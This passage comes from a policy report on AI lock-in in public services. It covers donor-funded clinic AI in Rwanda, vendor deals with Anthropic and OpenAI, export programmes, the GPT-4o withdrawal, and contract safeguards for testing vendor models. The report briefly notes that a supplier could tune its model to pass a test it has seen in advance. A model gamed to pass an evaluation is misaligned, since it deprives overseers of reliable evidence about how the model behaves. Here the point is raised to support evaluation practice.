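| Size | 39,849 visits in 15 clinics | 9,691 patients in 16 clinics |
| What it measured | Clinicians' errors | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI | Failure in 2.2% of cases with AI and 2.0% without |

The first set of results comes from OpenAI and the second from *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), and they can both be right. The trial also found better record-keeping and treatment planning, according to ReachMD, but these gains made no measurable difference to how patients fared over two weeks. Treatment rarely failed in either group, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

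Two weeks is also too short for some benefits to appear. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a Nairobi clinician credits AI Consult with helping her find a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. The infant might have seemed well 14 days later even without the diagnosis. Still, a donor that counts clinicians' errors would call the tool a success, while a ministry that counts recoveries might hire nurses instead.

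Rwanda has people who could evaluate AI tools locally. PATH, a global health non-profit, led a trial of AI for community health workers with the government's Rwanda Biomedical Centre, the University of Global Health Equity and Digital Umuganda. In an opinion piece on allAfrica, a co-founder of the drug company Akagera Medicines proposed a small review group under the health ministry to vet tools and monitor them in clinics. If such a group kept its test cases, it could test a rival model on them before a tool's grant funding ended.

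### Rwanda's agreement with Anthropic

In February 2026 Rwanda signed a three-year memorandum of understanding with the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic promised to support the health ministry's work on cervical cancer, malaria and maternal deaths. It also gave government developers its model Claude and its programming tool Claude Code, along with training and usage credits. The agreement incorporated an earlier education deal that included 2,000 Claude licences for teachers.

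Neither side has published the text of the memorandum, which is non-binding. In *Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda's Government. But Who is Accountable?*, Sofi (2026) argues that the dependence it creates will bind Rwanda anyway, and that no outside body had to review the memorandum. Sofi also expects real benefits and thinks Rwanda is making a calculated bet on attracting technology partners early.

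Experts interviewed in *Is Anthropic building Rwanda's AI future — or its dependence?* (Harris, 2026) disagreed about the training. Ayantola Alayande of the Global Center on AI Governance called the deal a polite form of "market capture", because public-sector programmers would learn one company's tools. Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown University, saw it as a positive step in building African capacity. Much of what a programmer learns with one AI coding tool carries over to another, so the training probably creates a weaker tie to the company than a clinic's records and routines do.

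For now, the agreement gives Rwanda a second supplier, but not one it could easily switch to. OpenAI's technology is going into clinics, while Anthropic works with developers and has discussed a national health planning system with the government. If OpenAI raised its price, the ministry would have engineers who know Claude, but they would have to connect it to the clinics' software and test its medical advice in Kinyarwanda before nurses could use it instead. Keeping a second model ready in even five clinics would give the ministry a much stronger bargaining position.

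The two suppliers also share a donor. In May 2026 the Gates Foundation and Anthropic committed $200 million over four years to health, education and economic programmes in several regions. Anthropic's half consists of Claude credits and technical support, according to *Without an Exit Plan, AI Partnerships Risk Becoming the New Tied Aid* (George, 2026). The partners plan to release datasets and performance tests that other developers can use, and a foundation director told Reuters that governments' fear of lock-in had influenced this plan. Public tests of medical advice in African languages would let a ministry compare suppliers fairly cheaply. The tests would also contain value choices, such as whether an unnecessary referral loses as many points as a missed one.

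### Export packages from the United States

On 23 July 2025, the day he signed the order on neutral models, President Trump signed another, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. It told the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program and invite proposals from groups of companies. Each proposal has to cover a "full stack", meaning all the layers a country needs to run AI:

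- chips, servers, data storage, networks and cloud services
- systems for preparing and labelling data
- AI models, and measures to keep them secure
- applications for particular uses, such as health care, education or farming

Companies must name the countries they want to sell to and explain who would build, own and run the data centres. The US government can support the packages it selects with loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance and feasibility studies. Most of this support finances a sale, so the recipient normally still pays, though later or at a lower rate. The order also states that the United States wants other countries to adopt its standards and ways of governing AI as well as its products.

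A bundle helps a small ministry that may not have the engineers to fit the parts together itself. But choosing a cloud provider can then also mean choosing a chatbot. If the ministry later wants a model that treats referrals differently, it needs to know whether the data centre is allowed to run a competitor's model and whether the clinic software will work with one. American chips can run Chinese or Swiss models, so any obstacle is more likely to be in the contract or the software than in the hardware.

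Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, criticise the programme from the standpoint of American interests. They want the administration to use it as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. That makes sense for American taxpayers, who gain nothing when public money supports a sale that needed no support. Recipients might prefer the programme as it is, because a government that uses exports as statecraft expects something in return and could easily attach more conditions.

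### Models and training from China

China's offer relies more on open models. A ministry can download a version of Alibaba's Qwen or a DeepSeek model, run it on its own computers and adapt it, as Singapore did. In September 2024 the Chinese government also published a plan to build AI capacity in developing countries and promised ten training programmes by the end of 2025. In July 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation with headquarters in Shanghai.

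Downloading a model avoids some of the concerns about Rwanda's deals, because the maker can't withdraw the copy or raise the price of using it. The ministry still needs chips, electricity and engineers, and it also takes on the political leanings that evaluators have measured in Chinese models. Courses can also get officials used to working with one family of models.

Other Chinese technology exports are much harder to stop using. Sofi writes that Huawei built about 70 per cent of Africa's 4G mobile network, and that some governments now find it too expensive and too politically difficult to switch. African Business' *Building AI on African terms* (2026) therefore raises concerns about dependence on both powers.

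| Offer | What the recipient gets | What could end or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon 1000 | OpenAI's technology, funding and support | The funding runs out, OpenAI changes its model, or Washington restricts it |
| Anthropic's agreement with Rwanda | Claude, credits and training | The credits run out, Anthropic changes its model, or Washington restricts it |
| American export package | Chips, cloud, models and applications together | Loan terms, contracts and US export rules |
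| Downloaded Chinese model | A copy to run and alter | Mostly the recipient's own shortage of chips, money or staff |

### Why a gift can be harder to leave than a purchase

For decades after the Second World War, rich countries often required recipients to spend aid on the donor country's goods. George cites an estimate from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that tying aid this way raises project costs by 15 to 30 per cent. Credits that work with only one company's model can have a similar effect without any formal obligation, because a ministry that chooses another model has to pay for it itself.

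The US agencies that got chatbots for a dollar had regular technology budgets and a choice of suppliers, but a ministry that receives a tool as aid may never have had a budget for it.

Suppose a donor pays for an AI tool in 200 clinics for three years. Using the model costs $120,000 a year, which the donor's credits cover. A rival would charge $70,000 a year, but moving to it would take $300,000 for retraining, testing in the local language and reconnecting the records. When the credits run out, the ministry has these choices:

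| Choice | Cost in the first year | Cost over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the donated model | $120,000 | $720,000 |
| Move to the rival | $370,000 | $720,000 |
| Close the service | $0 | $0, but the clinics lose the tool |

The move would cost the ministry $300,000 and save it $50,000 a year, so it would take six years to pay for itself. Few finance ministries will advance the money on those terms. If the donor had set it aside at the start, the ministry would be $50,000 better off after the first year. George points out that Anthropic's public announcement of the Rwandan agreement doesn't include the price of Claude after the credits end or Rwanda's rights if it wants to leave.

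The same obstacle makes value choices hard to change. If the health ministry finds after three years that the tool sends too many families to distant hospitals, and the supplier won't adjust it, correcting the fault also costs $300,000. The ministry might never discover the fault, because the donor usually decides what the evaluation measures, and an evaluation of clinicians' errors against the guidelines won't include families' bus fares.

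Staff training also makes it harder to switch models, especially in a poor country with fewer people to spare. If the only six engineers who understand the clinic system were trained on one model, the ministry has to take them off other work to try a second.

### What happens without the aid

Many of these ministries would not have bought an AI tool if none had been donated. Sub-Saharan Africa is short of about 5.6 million health workers, and Rwanda has one for every 1,000 people, a quarter of the recommended number. Adegoke (2026) notes in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* that Horizon 1000 was launched about a year after the Trump administration shut down USAID, the main American aid agency. In allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026), Gates warns that health inequality will deepen if AI reaches Africa only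 after it has benefited richer countries.

In Chad, the Global Fund, which finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, set up mobile clinics with the government to screen Sudanese refugees for tuberculosis. The camps had no radiologists, and Peter Sands, the fund's chief executive, said there was no alternative to having AI read the scans. A diagnosis matters more to a refugee with untreated tuberculosis than which company made the software. Sands also warned that many African clinics lack an internet connection and some lack power, so AI isn't always the most useful thing to fund.

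Recipients also have some bargaining power. Rwanda dealt with Anthropic while preparing for Horizon 1000, and it also has a Gates Foundation pledge of up to $7.5 million for a national centre to spread AI, according to allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026). Kenya signed its own declaration with Anthropic, according to Nyambura's *Kenya signs AI deal with Claude to boost public-sector skills*. Munga (2026) argues that Washington needs partners such as Kenya for its global AI plans. iAfrica reports that draft policies from Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya identify dependence on American technology companies as a threat, and that governments are pushing for better terms.

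The extent of this power depends on what a country can refuse. By August 2026, 34 countries had signed health agreements with the United States, some of which include access to health data. George cites a report that Uganda's agreement gives American officials direct access to nine national health data systems for seven years, although the agreement calls for removing personal identifiers from shared data. A government that needs medicines this year can't easily hold out for better data terms. Kenya's agreement could at least be challenged in court, and the case was still running in October.

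### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to shut off access to two of its most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on national security grounds (Whitehead, 2026, *US Government Orders Anthropic to Shut Off Access to Claude Fable 5*). The order was an export control, which restricts what foreigners may receive, but Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). On 1 July, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that the Commerce Department had given permission and that the models would return.

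The order probably did little damage to public services. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only three days earlier, according to its announcement, so hardly any ministry could have built a clinic tool on it. The order also named just two models, so customers could still use older ones. A similar order against a model that clinics had used for two years would do far more harm.

The suspension showed that the US government could cut off a commercial model that people were using around the world. Anthropic then decided to cut off everyone. Foreign users had no part in either decision, and a contract with Anthropic would have helped them little, because a company can't promise to disobey its own government.

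A second American supplier protects a ministry if one company goes bankrupt or raises its prices, but protects it much less against the US government, which can restrict OpenAI and Google too. The Pentagon was better protected from its supplier that year because it had its own copy of Claude, whereas a clinic that rents a model over the internet has no copy. If Rwanda kept even a weaker model on its own computers, nurses could still look up doses during a suspension. Switching suppliers in a hurry would change how the system handles referrals and warnings, probably before anyone had tested the new model's behavior in Kinyarwanda.

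### An identity platform built to avoid lock-in

Donors have tried before to pay for a government system without making the government dependent on the system's developer. In 2018 the International Institute of Information Technology in Bangalore started the Modular Open Source Identity Platform (MOSIP), with money from the Gates Foundation, Tata Trusts and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm. MOSIP is free software for national identity systems. A government can use it to register residents, give each a unique number and let other agencies check their identities.

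Some governments had bought such systems from a single company and found that only that company could repair or extend them. MOSIP tries to prevent this by letting the government inspect and change the code, or hire anyone else to do so. It also publishes the interfaces through which fingerprint scanners and other parts connect, so that products from competing firms should fit. Such an interface is a gateway, a converter or shared connection that lets otherwise incompatible systems work together.

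The evidence for MOSIP is mixed. Morocco and the Philippines have both adopted it, and the Philippines has used it to register more than 80 million people, so it works at national scale. But MOSIP doesn't include the software that compares each new person's fingerprints, face or irises with everyone else's to catch double registrations. Governments buy that from specialist companies, and Morocco and the Philippines both chose the French firm IDEMIA. The published interface should make it possible to replace IDEMIA without replacing the rest, but a government would still have to load tens of millions of records into a new product, test its error rates and keep the service running meanwhile. The best evidence would be a country that had made this switch at a modest price. So far, most of the case for MOSIP rests on its design and on how many countries have adopted it.

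Open code also requires engineers who can work on it. A ministry without them hires a contractor to install and maintain MOSIP, and can become as dependent on that contractor as it would have been on a software company. But it is still better off, because another contractor can read the same code.

A similar arrangement could work for Horizon 1000. The health ministry would own the prompts, the test cases, and the software between its patient records and the model. Each supplier would connect to that software through a published interface. This would be much cheaper than training a Rwandan model. It would work less neatly for models than for fingerprint scanners, because two models can fit the same interface and still give a nurse different advice.

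MOSIP does little to address the value choices in an identity system. Its design assumes that the state should give each resident one number, usually backed by biometric data. Officials still have to decide what happens to a farm worker whose fingerprints have worn away. In Morocco, residents also need the identity number to join a social registry that scores households to decide who gets benefits. The government can rewrite MOSIP's code or replace IDEMIA without changing any household's score.

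## Whether a widely used chatbot fixes what people expect of it

A ministry can replace a supplier or rewrite a system prompt, but by then people may have grown used to the old chatbot's manner. Claimants who have spent five years with a chatbot that sends everyone to a lawyer might distrust a new one that explains appeals itself. If enough of them did, public demand would keep the old value choice in place after the contract and software were gone. Researchers have suggested that chatbots and their users may reinforce each other's beliefs, and that the first widely used chatbots may shape what the public wants from AI.

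### A loop between chatbots and their users

AI companies train models partly on what people write and which answers they prefer. The models influence people's opinions, which then go into the training of later models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly shift.

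Their mathematical model describes people estimating a number. Suppose 100 caseworkers want to know what share of flagged claims is fraudulent. Each sees a few cases, forms an estimate and tells the chatbot, which combines the estimates and reports the result to everyone. The caseworkers treat the chatbot's figure as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own earlier estimates. So they count the same cases twice, and the chatbot counts them again when the caseworkers report back.

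The harm depends on how much weight each side gives the other. Let λ<sub>1</sub> be the weight the chatbot gives each person's estimate, and λ<sub>2</sub> the weight each person gives the chatbot's. A weight of 1 accepts the other side's stated confidence in full, and a weight of 0.1 discounts it to a tenth. With N participants, including the chatbot, the evidence in the chatbot's estimate goes out to N − 1 people and comes back from all of them. Each round trip therefore multiplies its weight by

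(N − 1) × λ<sub>1</sub> × λ<sub>2</sub>.

| Weight each side gives the other | Multiplier with 100 caseworkers | Weight of old evidence after three round trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 64 |

If the multiplier is above 1, old evidence gains weight exponentially, while new cases arrive at a steady rate and can't outweigh it. Errors in the first few cases then decide the result, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the group has no chance of settling on the true share. If the multiplier is 1 or less, the group eventually settles on the true share.

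With a million users, the two weights only have to exceed 0.001 for the group to go wrong. But people tend to give each opinion less weight as the crowd gets larger, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, so the condition may be harder to meet than this figure suggests. It also depends on how training combines people's views. If a company averages them instead of adding them up as separate pieces of evidence, λ<sub>1</sub> falls to 1/(N − 1) and the multiplier is λ<sub>2</sub>. The group then goes wrong only if people give the chatbot more weight than its stated confidence deserves.

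In its basic form, the model also holds trust constant, which is realistic only where people never find out whether the advice was good. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes two experiments. When participants got feedback after each conversation, their reliance on helpful and unhelpful assistants diverged. In the second experiment, psychology students got no feedback, and their reliance didn't change. Many claimants get no feedback either, because if a chatbot talks someone out of appealing, she never learns whether she would have won.

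The model fits value choices less well. Where to set the cutoff for a fraud score, for example, has no correct answer in the way that the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent does. The model can at most suggest that opinions on such questions would converge.

### Simulated opinions

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 artificial people, all run on OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 nano. Each started with an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round, they consulted an "authority", run on the same model, which had read all their opinions and presented a summary of them as expertise. A larger model then placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

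On whether US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier, the opinions began in two camps with an average near 0.5. After 200 rounds, almost all were close to 0.9. On each of the other three topics, opinions also ended near one extreme.

The simulation shows that the loop can work in ordinary language as well as in equations. However, the researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the authority, and none of them received new evidence. Language models may also converge for reasons specific to them. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports that when models keep talking to each other, their vocabulary can grow while the range of what they talk about narrows. Real people might keep adding new ideas, and the paper leaves open the long-term result of mixing people and models.

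### What people wrote before and after an update

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, the collection of conversations also used in the experiments on post-training. Their version contained 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's models over a year. They removed 97,809 that looked like automated requests, then measured how varied the remaining messages were.

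A language model first extracted 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, and the researchers arranged these in a tree that groups related concepts in clusters. For any two concepts in people's messages, they found the smallest cluster that contains both. The diversity score is

1 − log(average of all concepts ÷ concepts in that cluster) ÷ log(all concepts).

If the tree had a million concepts and every pair met in a cluster of 1,000, the score would be 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Completely unrelated concepts score 1, and identical ones score 0. The main analysis used only the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

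| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Trend over the year, GPT-4 conversations | Diversity fell |
| Trend over the year, GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations | Diversity rose |
| Trend before and after each of three model updates | Turned downward at all three |
| The same heavy users before and after updates | Fell on all six measures, but significantly on only two |

The last comparison matters most, because it follows individuals and controls for language, time and other factors. The effects were small. On the two significant measures, each update was associated with a drop of about 0.1, roughly a seventh of the residual standard deviation. Both results come from 227 users, and neither would remain significant after a strict correction for running six tests. The researchers' preferred measure just missed significance (p = 0.07).

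#### Other explanations for the drops

Qiu and colleagues looked for sudden changes in trend on the day of an update, reasoning that most other influences change gradually. But an update could also change the trend that day for other reasons. A new version may answer more fully, so people ask fewer follow-up questions, or it may attract people with different interests. Either could happen even if the model had learned nothing from its users. The researchers assumed that each new version had absorbed recent human opinions, but did not measure whether it had. They concede that they aren't sure why the drops occurred.

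A later study makes the arrival of new users seem a more plausible cause. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot during six months of 2024. Individuals hardly changed how they used the chatbot. Usage across the whole user population changed about three times as much, mainly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users.

Hicke and Tomlinson examined a larger release of WildChat and concluded that it has too many experts and automated requests to represent typical users, though they did not repeat the diversity test. The share of conversations in which people wanted text written rose from 22.8 to 55.3 per cent, which could narrow the mix of subjects without changing anyone's beliefs. The drops in diversity are therefore worth investigating, but they are weak evidence that chatbots fix people's values.

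### A public used to obedient AI, or to ethical AI

MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, make a different argument, which doesn't depend on a loop of beliefs. They work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They use "character" to mean a system's stable tendencies in ethically significant situations, including tendencies that come from its system prompt and filters.

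One argument is that most people don't yet have firm expectations of how AI should behave, so the systems they meet first will shape those expectations. People used to AI with ethical commitments might be horrified when a model helps someone do wrong, while people used to obedient AI would see it as a tool and expect it to help with anything legal. Companies would build what their public expected, so either outcome could sustain itself. In Arthur's terms, each person who gets used to one kind of AI makes that kind more attractive to the next company deciding which to build.

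MacAskill and Davidson state the main objection themselves. Competition may force every company towards the character that sells best, or towards models that each customer can adjust. Users can also override a model's character with instructions, prompts or further training. Early choices would then wash out. They offer four replies, which apply to public services to different degrees:

| Reply | Their reasoning | How it applies to a benefits office |
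|---|---|---|
| Competition leaves room for choice | Companies with different cultures survive, and Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already behave differently | Well, since the office has to pick one of a few characters |
| Some changes cost almost nothing | Customers won't leave over behaviour that is rare or only mildly annoying | Well, since few claimants would notice whether a chatbot mentions the hardship fund |
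| Earlier choices shape later demand | Expectations, training data and employees' habits all carry over | Uncertain, since this is the claim in dispute |
| Working out limits early makes the change smoother | Governments will make demands of powerful AI anyway, so companies should seek agreement beforehand | Poorly, since this is advice on handling outside pressure and doesn't show that early choices survive it |

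The objection about instructions is much stronger for the office, which can write the system prompt, than for claimants, who can't edit it and may not know what to ask for.

If MacAskill and Davidson are right about demand, value lock-in also becomes harder to recognise. A minister who has learned to prefer obedience after ten years of using obedient chatbots would choose it again, so her choice wouldn't count as lock-in. Kidney specialists who had learned to trust the race multiplier were in a similar position before 2021.

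#### Whether people want more of the same

MacAskill and Davidson offer reasoning but no measurements, and studies of users give their reasoning mixed support. Hicke and Tomlinson cite a study of WildChat by Zhu and colleagues, which found that how people phrase requests settles within their first three to five conversations. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that people whose first AI was ChatGPT rated their satisfaction with it 1.34 points higher than people who had switched from another product. Those who started with ChatGPT may have got used to it, but the ones who disliked it may also have stopped using it before the survey.

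Other results suggest the opposite, that familiarity can make people less keen on chatbots. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), 1,996 people talked to chatbots for a month. At first they found a chatbot that sought a relationship with them more engaging and likeable than one that avoided it, but the appeal faded, while their view of how helpful it was stayed the same. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that people who had used a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations were slightly less likely than a control group to think it acceptable to seek advice from chatbots.

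### The much larger claim about the far future

MacAskill had earlier made a far bolder argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), that events this century could influence civilisation's values for a meaningful fraction of its existence. In the main example, a dominant world power trains an advanced AI to enforce a constitution, stores copies of the AI in several places, and checks later versions against the original. Rulers' values could also last because the rulers stop dying of old age or design a population that shares those values.

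Such control wouldn't have to be permanent from the start. A government that was secure for 10 years could use that time to secure its power for another 20, and then another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He also counts as lock-in cases where rulers could change course but never want to, which this report's definition of value lock-in excludes.

The claim about public services is much weaker than the claim that a world government could fix its values for a million years, and so much easier to defend. A chatbot's behaviour only has to outlast a contract or a minister to harm claimants, and a court, an election or a new supplier can still end it. A supplier could entrench itself on a small scale, for example by using a three-year contract to help write the acceptance test for the next one. This risk doesn't depend on immortal rulers, and a benefits office that can't change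 its chatbot is no evidence for the stronger claim.

### The reaction to the withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI gave researchers an unplanned test of whether people resist a change in a chatbot's character when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the old model as an option. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

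Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work. Many users objected to losing their choice of model, and one wrote, "We paid for model choices, not a single forced funnel."

In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages, up to March 2026. Of those that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent cited trust or a relationship, 31 per cent its style or the quality of its answers, and 28 per cent the lack of an equivalent. Only 2 per cent of all interpretable posts were mainly about alternatives, though some users were making their own, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

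These people cared enough to post, and they came from a few thousand accounts. When OpenAI (2026) announced the final withdrawal, it said 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure understates the attachment, because OpenAI had brought the model back for paying customers, who had to select it. Still, the great majority used whatever the new default was, and their expectations seem to have changed with the product.

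OpenAI credited the protesters' feedback with shaping GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and let users adjust their warmth. The company built these models partly to match what users had liked in an old one, which is the kind of carry-over that MacAskill and Davidson predict. But OpenAI withdrew even GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

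#### What had changed in the model

Many protesters said the newer models had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and self-harm. An automated judge scored each answer from 1 to 10.

| Quality | GPT-4o | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Noticing a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
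| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

The difference in empathy was not statistically significant, but the other two differences were. In a conversation with a minor about self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 on detecting the crisis in the early turns, while GPT-5 mini never scored below 7.8.

The protesters may still have been right that something was missing. Keeman and Keeman ran their tests outside ChatGPT, on a smaller relative of the model that replaced GPT-4o, and their scale may not capture the warmth or rhythm that people missed. But if the scores are roughly right, some users were demanding the return of a model that was worse at recognising people in danger. A public body that corrects its chatbot could meet the same resistance, even from people the correction protects.

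For the benefits office, that resistance is more likely to come from staff than from claimants. A caseworker may use the chatbot all day, but a claimant might use it three times a year and has little chance to grow attached to it. When the State Department replaced Claude in StateChat, its staff could not protest by cancelling a subscription, as ChatGPT's customers could.

### Telling people that a system creates dependence

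People might also turn against a chatbot because it has become hard to remove. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested this in a survey experiment with 1,198 people in the United Kingdom. Each person read three short descriptions of government work, on taxes, welfare benefits and bail decisions. In some versions people did the work, and in others AI did it with clear advantages. Other versions described the advantages but added a warning, for example that the government would come to depend on AI and lose its human expertise.

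| Version | Trust in government | Sense of losing control, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI does it, with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI does it, with benefits and a warning about dependence | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |

Even AI that worked well made people feel less in control, though they trusted the government more. Adding the warning about dependence reversed the gain in trust. In the version without AI, 45.4 per cent wanted more AI, compared with 23 per cent when AI was already doing the work well. The lower figure may only mean that the description already included as much AI as people wanted, but after a warning, roughly two thirds wanted less.

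Separate warnings that AI decisions are hard to understand or hard to challenge had almost the same effect as the warning about dependence, with scores for lost control of 5.43 and 5.36. Dependence may not have been what troubled people most, and perhaps any serious warning would have had a similar effect. But in a pre-test with 301 people, those who read about dependence were much more likely to agree that the government could no longer function without AI, so they had understood the warning.

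The experiment measured people's opinions minutes after they read about an imagined service. It did not test whether they would stop using a real one, which claimants usually can't do. It also did not separate dependence on AI in general from dependence on one supplier or one set of values. The results do suggest that people won't simply come to accept whatever system they have if someone tells them about the dependence, but an office that is pleased with its chatbot has little reason to tell them.

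### Which parts of the claim have support

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Some people strongly resist a change in a chatbot's character | Shown, for a small minority of ChatGPT users |
| Warnings about dependence reduce support for government AI | Shown, for opinions about imagined services |
| People's ways of using chatbots are slow to change | Shown, but for tasks and phrasing, not values |
| Chatbots and users who trust each other can settle on a false belief | Modelled, in equations and simulations |
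| Model updates narrow what people write about | Observed in one unusual dataset, with the cause unknown |
| A public used to obedient AI will demand obedient AI | Conjecture, with mixed indirect evidence |
| Advanced AI could fix values for a large part of civilisation's future | Conjecture |

A benefits office could test the claim about expectations at fairly low cost by randomly giving half its claimants a chatbot that explains appeals and the other half one that refers them to a lawyer, with a human adviser available to both. After six months, it could let everyone try both versions and choose. If most people in both groups chose the version they already had, that would be evidence that the version they were given first had shaped what they wanted.

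## What keeps later correction possible

A public body can correct a value choice only if somebody notices it, somebody has the authority to change it, an alternative exists, and the body can afford the change. The kidney correction met all four conditions. A benefits office with a rented chatbot may meet none of them unless it prepared before signing the contract.

### Noticing the choice

The office can catch many changes in its chatbot's values if staff put the same short cases to the old and new versions at every update. Officials would write cases in which values matter and decide in advance what an acceptable answer must contain. For example, a claimant might ask whether babysitting money counts as income, a father might ask whether an appeal is worth the trouble, or a woman facing eviction might not know that the hardship fund exists.

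The set has to be fairly large. Suppose the old version mentions the hardship fund in 80 per cent of the cases that call for it, and the new version in 70 per cent. With 50 such cases, chance alone would produce a gap that big about one time in four. With 200, it would do so about one time in 50, so the office could reasonably ask the supplier what had changed.

The office should own these cases and keep them from the supplier, which could otherwise tune the model to pass. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) tells US agencies to run independent evaluations on data that they define and the vendor can't see. With a rented model, the supplier's computers receive every question the office asks, so the contract also has to stop the supplier from keeping the questions or training on them. The March draft of GSA's AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding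 of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), did this by counting the government's tests as government data.

Keeping a test secret makes its results hard to challenge, both for a contractor that fails it and for a citizen who suspects it of political bias. Publishing a quarter of the cases each year and replacing them with new ones would let outsiders judge the test without revealing all of it.

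GSA's final clause lets agencies test the system as their own users get it, with the prompt and filters in place. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, the technology consultant Zava (2026) advises buyers to run this test during the pilot, because a demonstration on a separate connection to the model reveals little about the service people will use.

#### Fixed versions and written records

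Staff can compare two versions of a model only while the old one runs. Suppliers often sell dated versions, which are meant to stay the same until the supplier retires them. According to Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later. OpenAI had scheduled its own testing service to shut down the same day, so a customer who had built its tests there would have had to rebuild them as well. The State Department's chatbot ran on Sonnet 4.5 until March, so the department would probably have needed a new model by the end of the year even without the president's order.

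Officials also need a record of who made each value choice and why. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies often don't record such knowledge. Its report *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies and found that none of the agencies systematically collected lessons from them. The Department of Veterans Affairs dropped a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts, because it didn't improve enough on existing tools to justify its cost. The department wrote down no lessons, although it was buying other AI for suicide prevention. Staff at FEMA, the disaster agency, noticed that a damage-assessment model had difficulty distinguishing types of dwelling. They told the vendor but kept no record of the problem, so colleagues using the same contract after another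 disaster might not have known about it.

The 13 purchases were not a random sample, and all four agencies agreed to change their policies. The FEMA case still shows how a value choice can go unnoticed. If the model misjudges damage to mobile homes, for example, help may reach their owners late without anyone having decided to delay it.

The British government publishes records of AI tools it uses. According to its record, the Cabinet Office's *Assist*, a writing tool for government communicators, draws on official communication standards and on the wider knowledge of a language model. The government wrote the standards and can revise them, but it inherited whatever value choices came with the model.

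Suppliers can help by publishing a model specification, which sets out how they intend a model to behave. OpenAI has published one since 2024. If a specification lists recommending a professional for legal questions as intended behavior, the office knows that reporting it as a bug won't change it. But models don't always follow their specifications, so the office still needs its own tests.

### Authority to change it

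If the tests show that the chatbot sends too many people to a lawyer, the office can edit its own system prompt, but any other change depends on its contract. The most useful contract rights let the office adjust the supplier's filters, delay an update, and return to an earlier version if the new one fails the tests.

American rules give agencies some protection when a vendor changes a model. OMB encourages agencies, but doesn't oblige them, to require vendors to restore a previous version when a new one falls short of performance standards. Under GSA's final clause, a contractor that wants to replace a model must make "reasonable efforts" to let the agency use the old and new models side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. That gives the agency time to test the successor but no right to refuse it, and Zava warns that the time is useful only to buyers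 that have their own tests. The clause also doesn't help much when the contractor resells another company's model. If the maker retires that model, the contractor has to tell the agency within five business days and make its best efforts to supply the successor.

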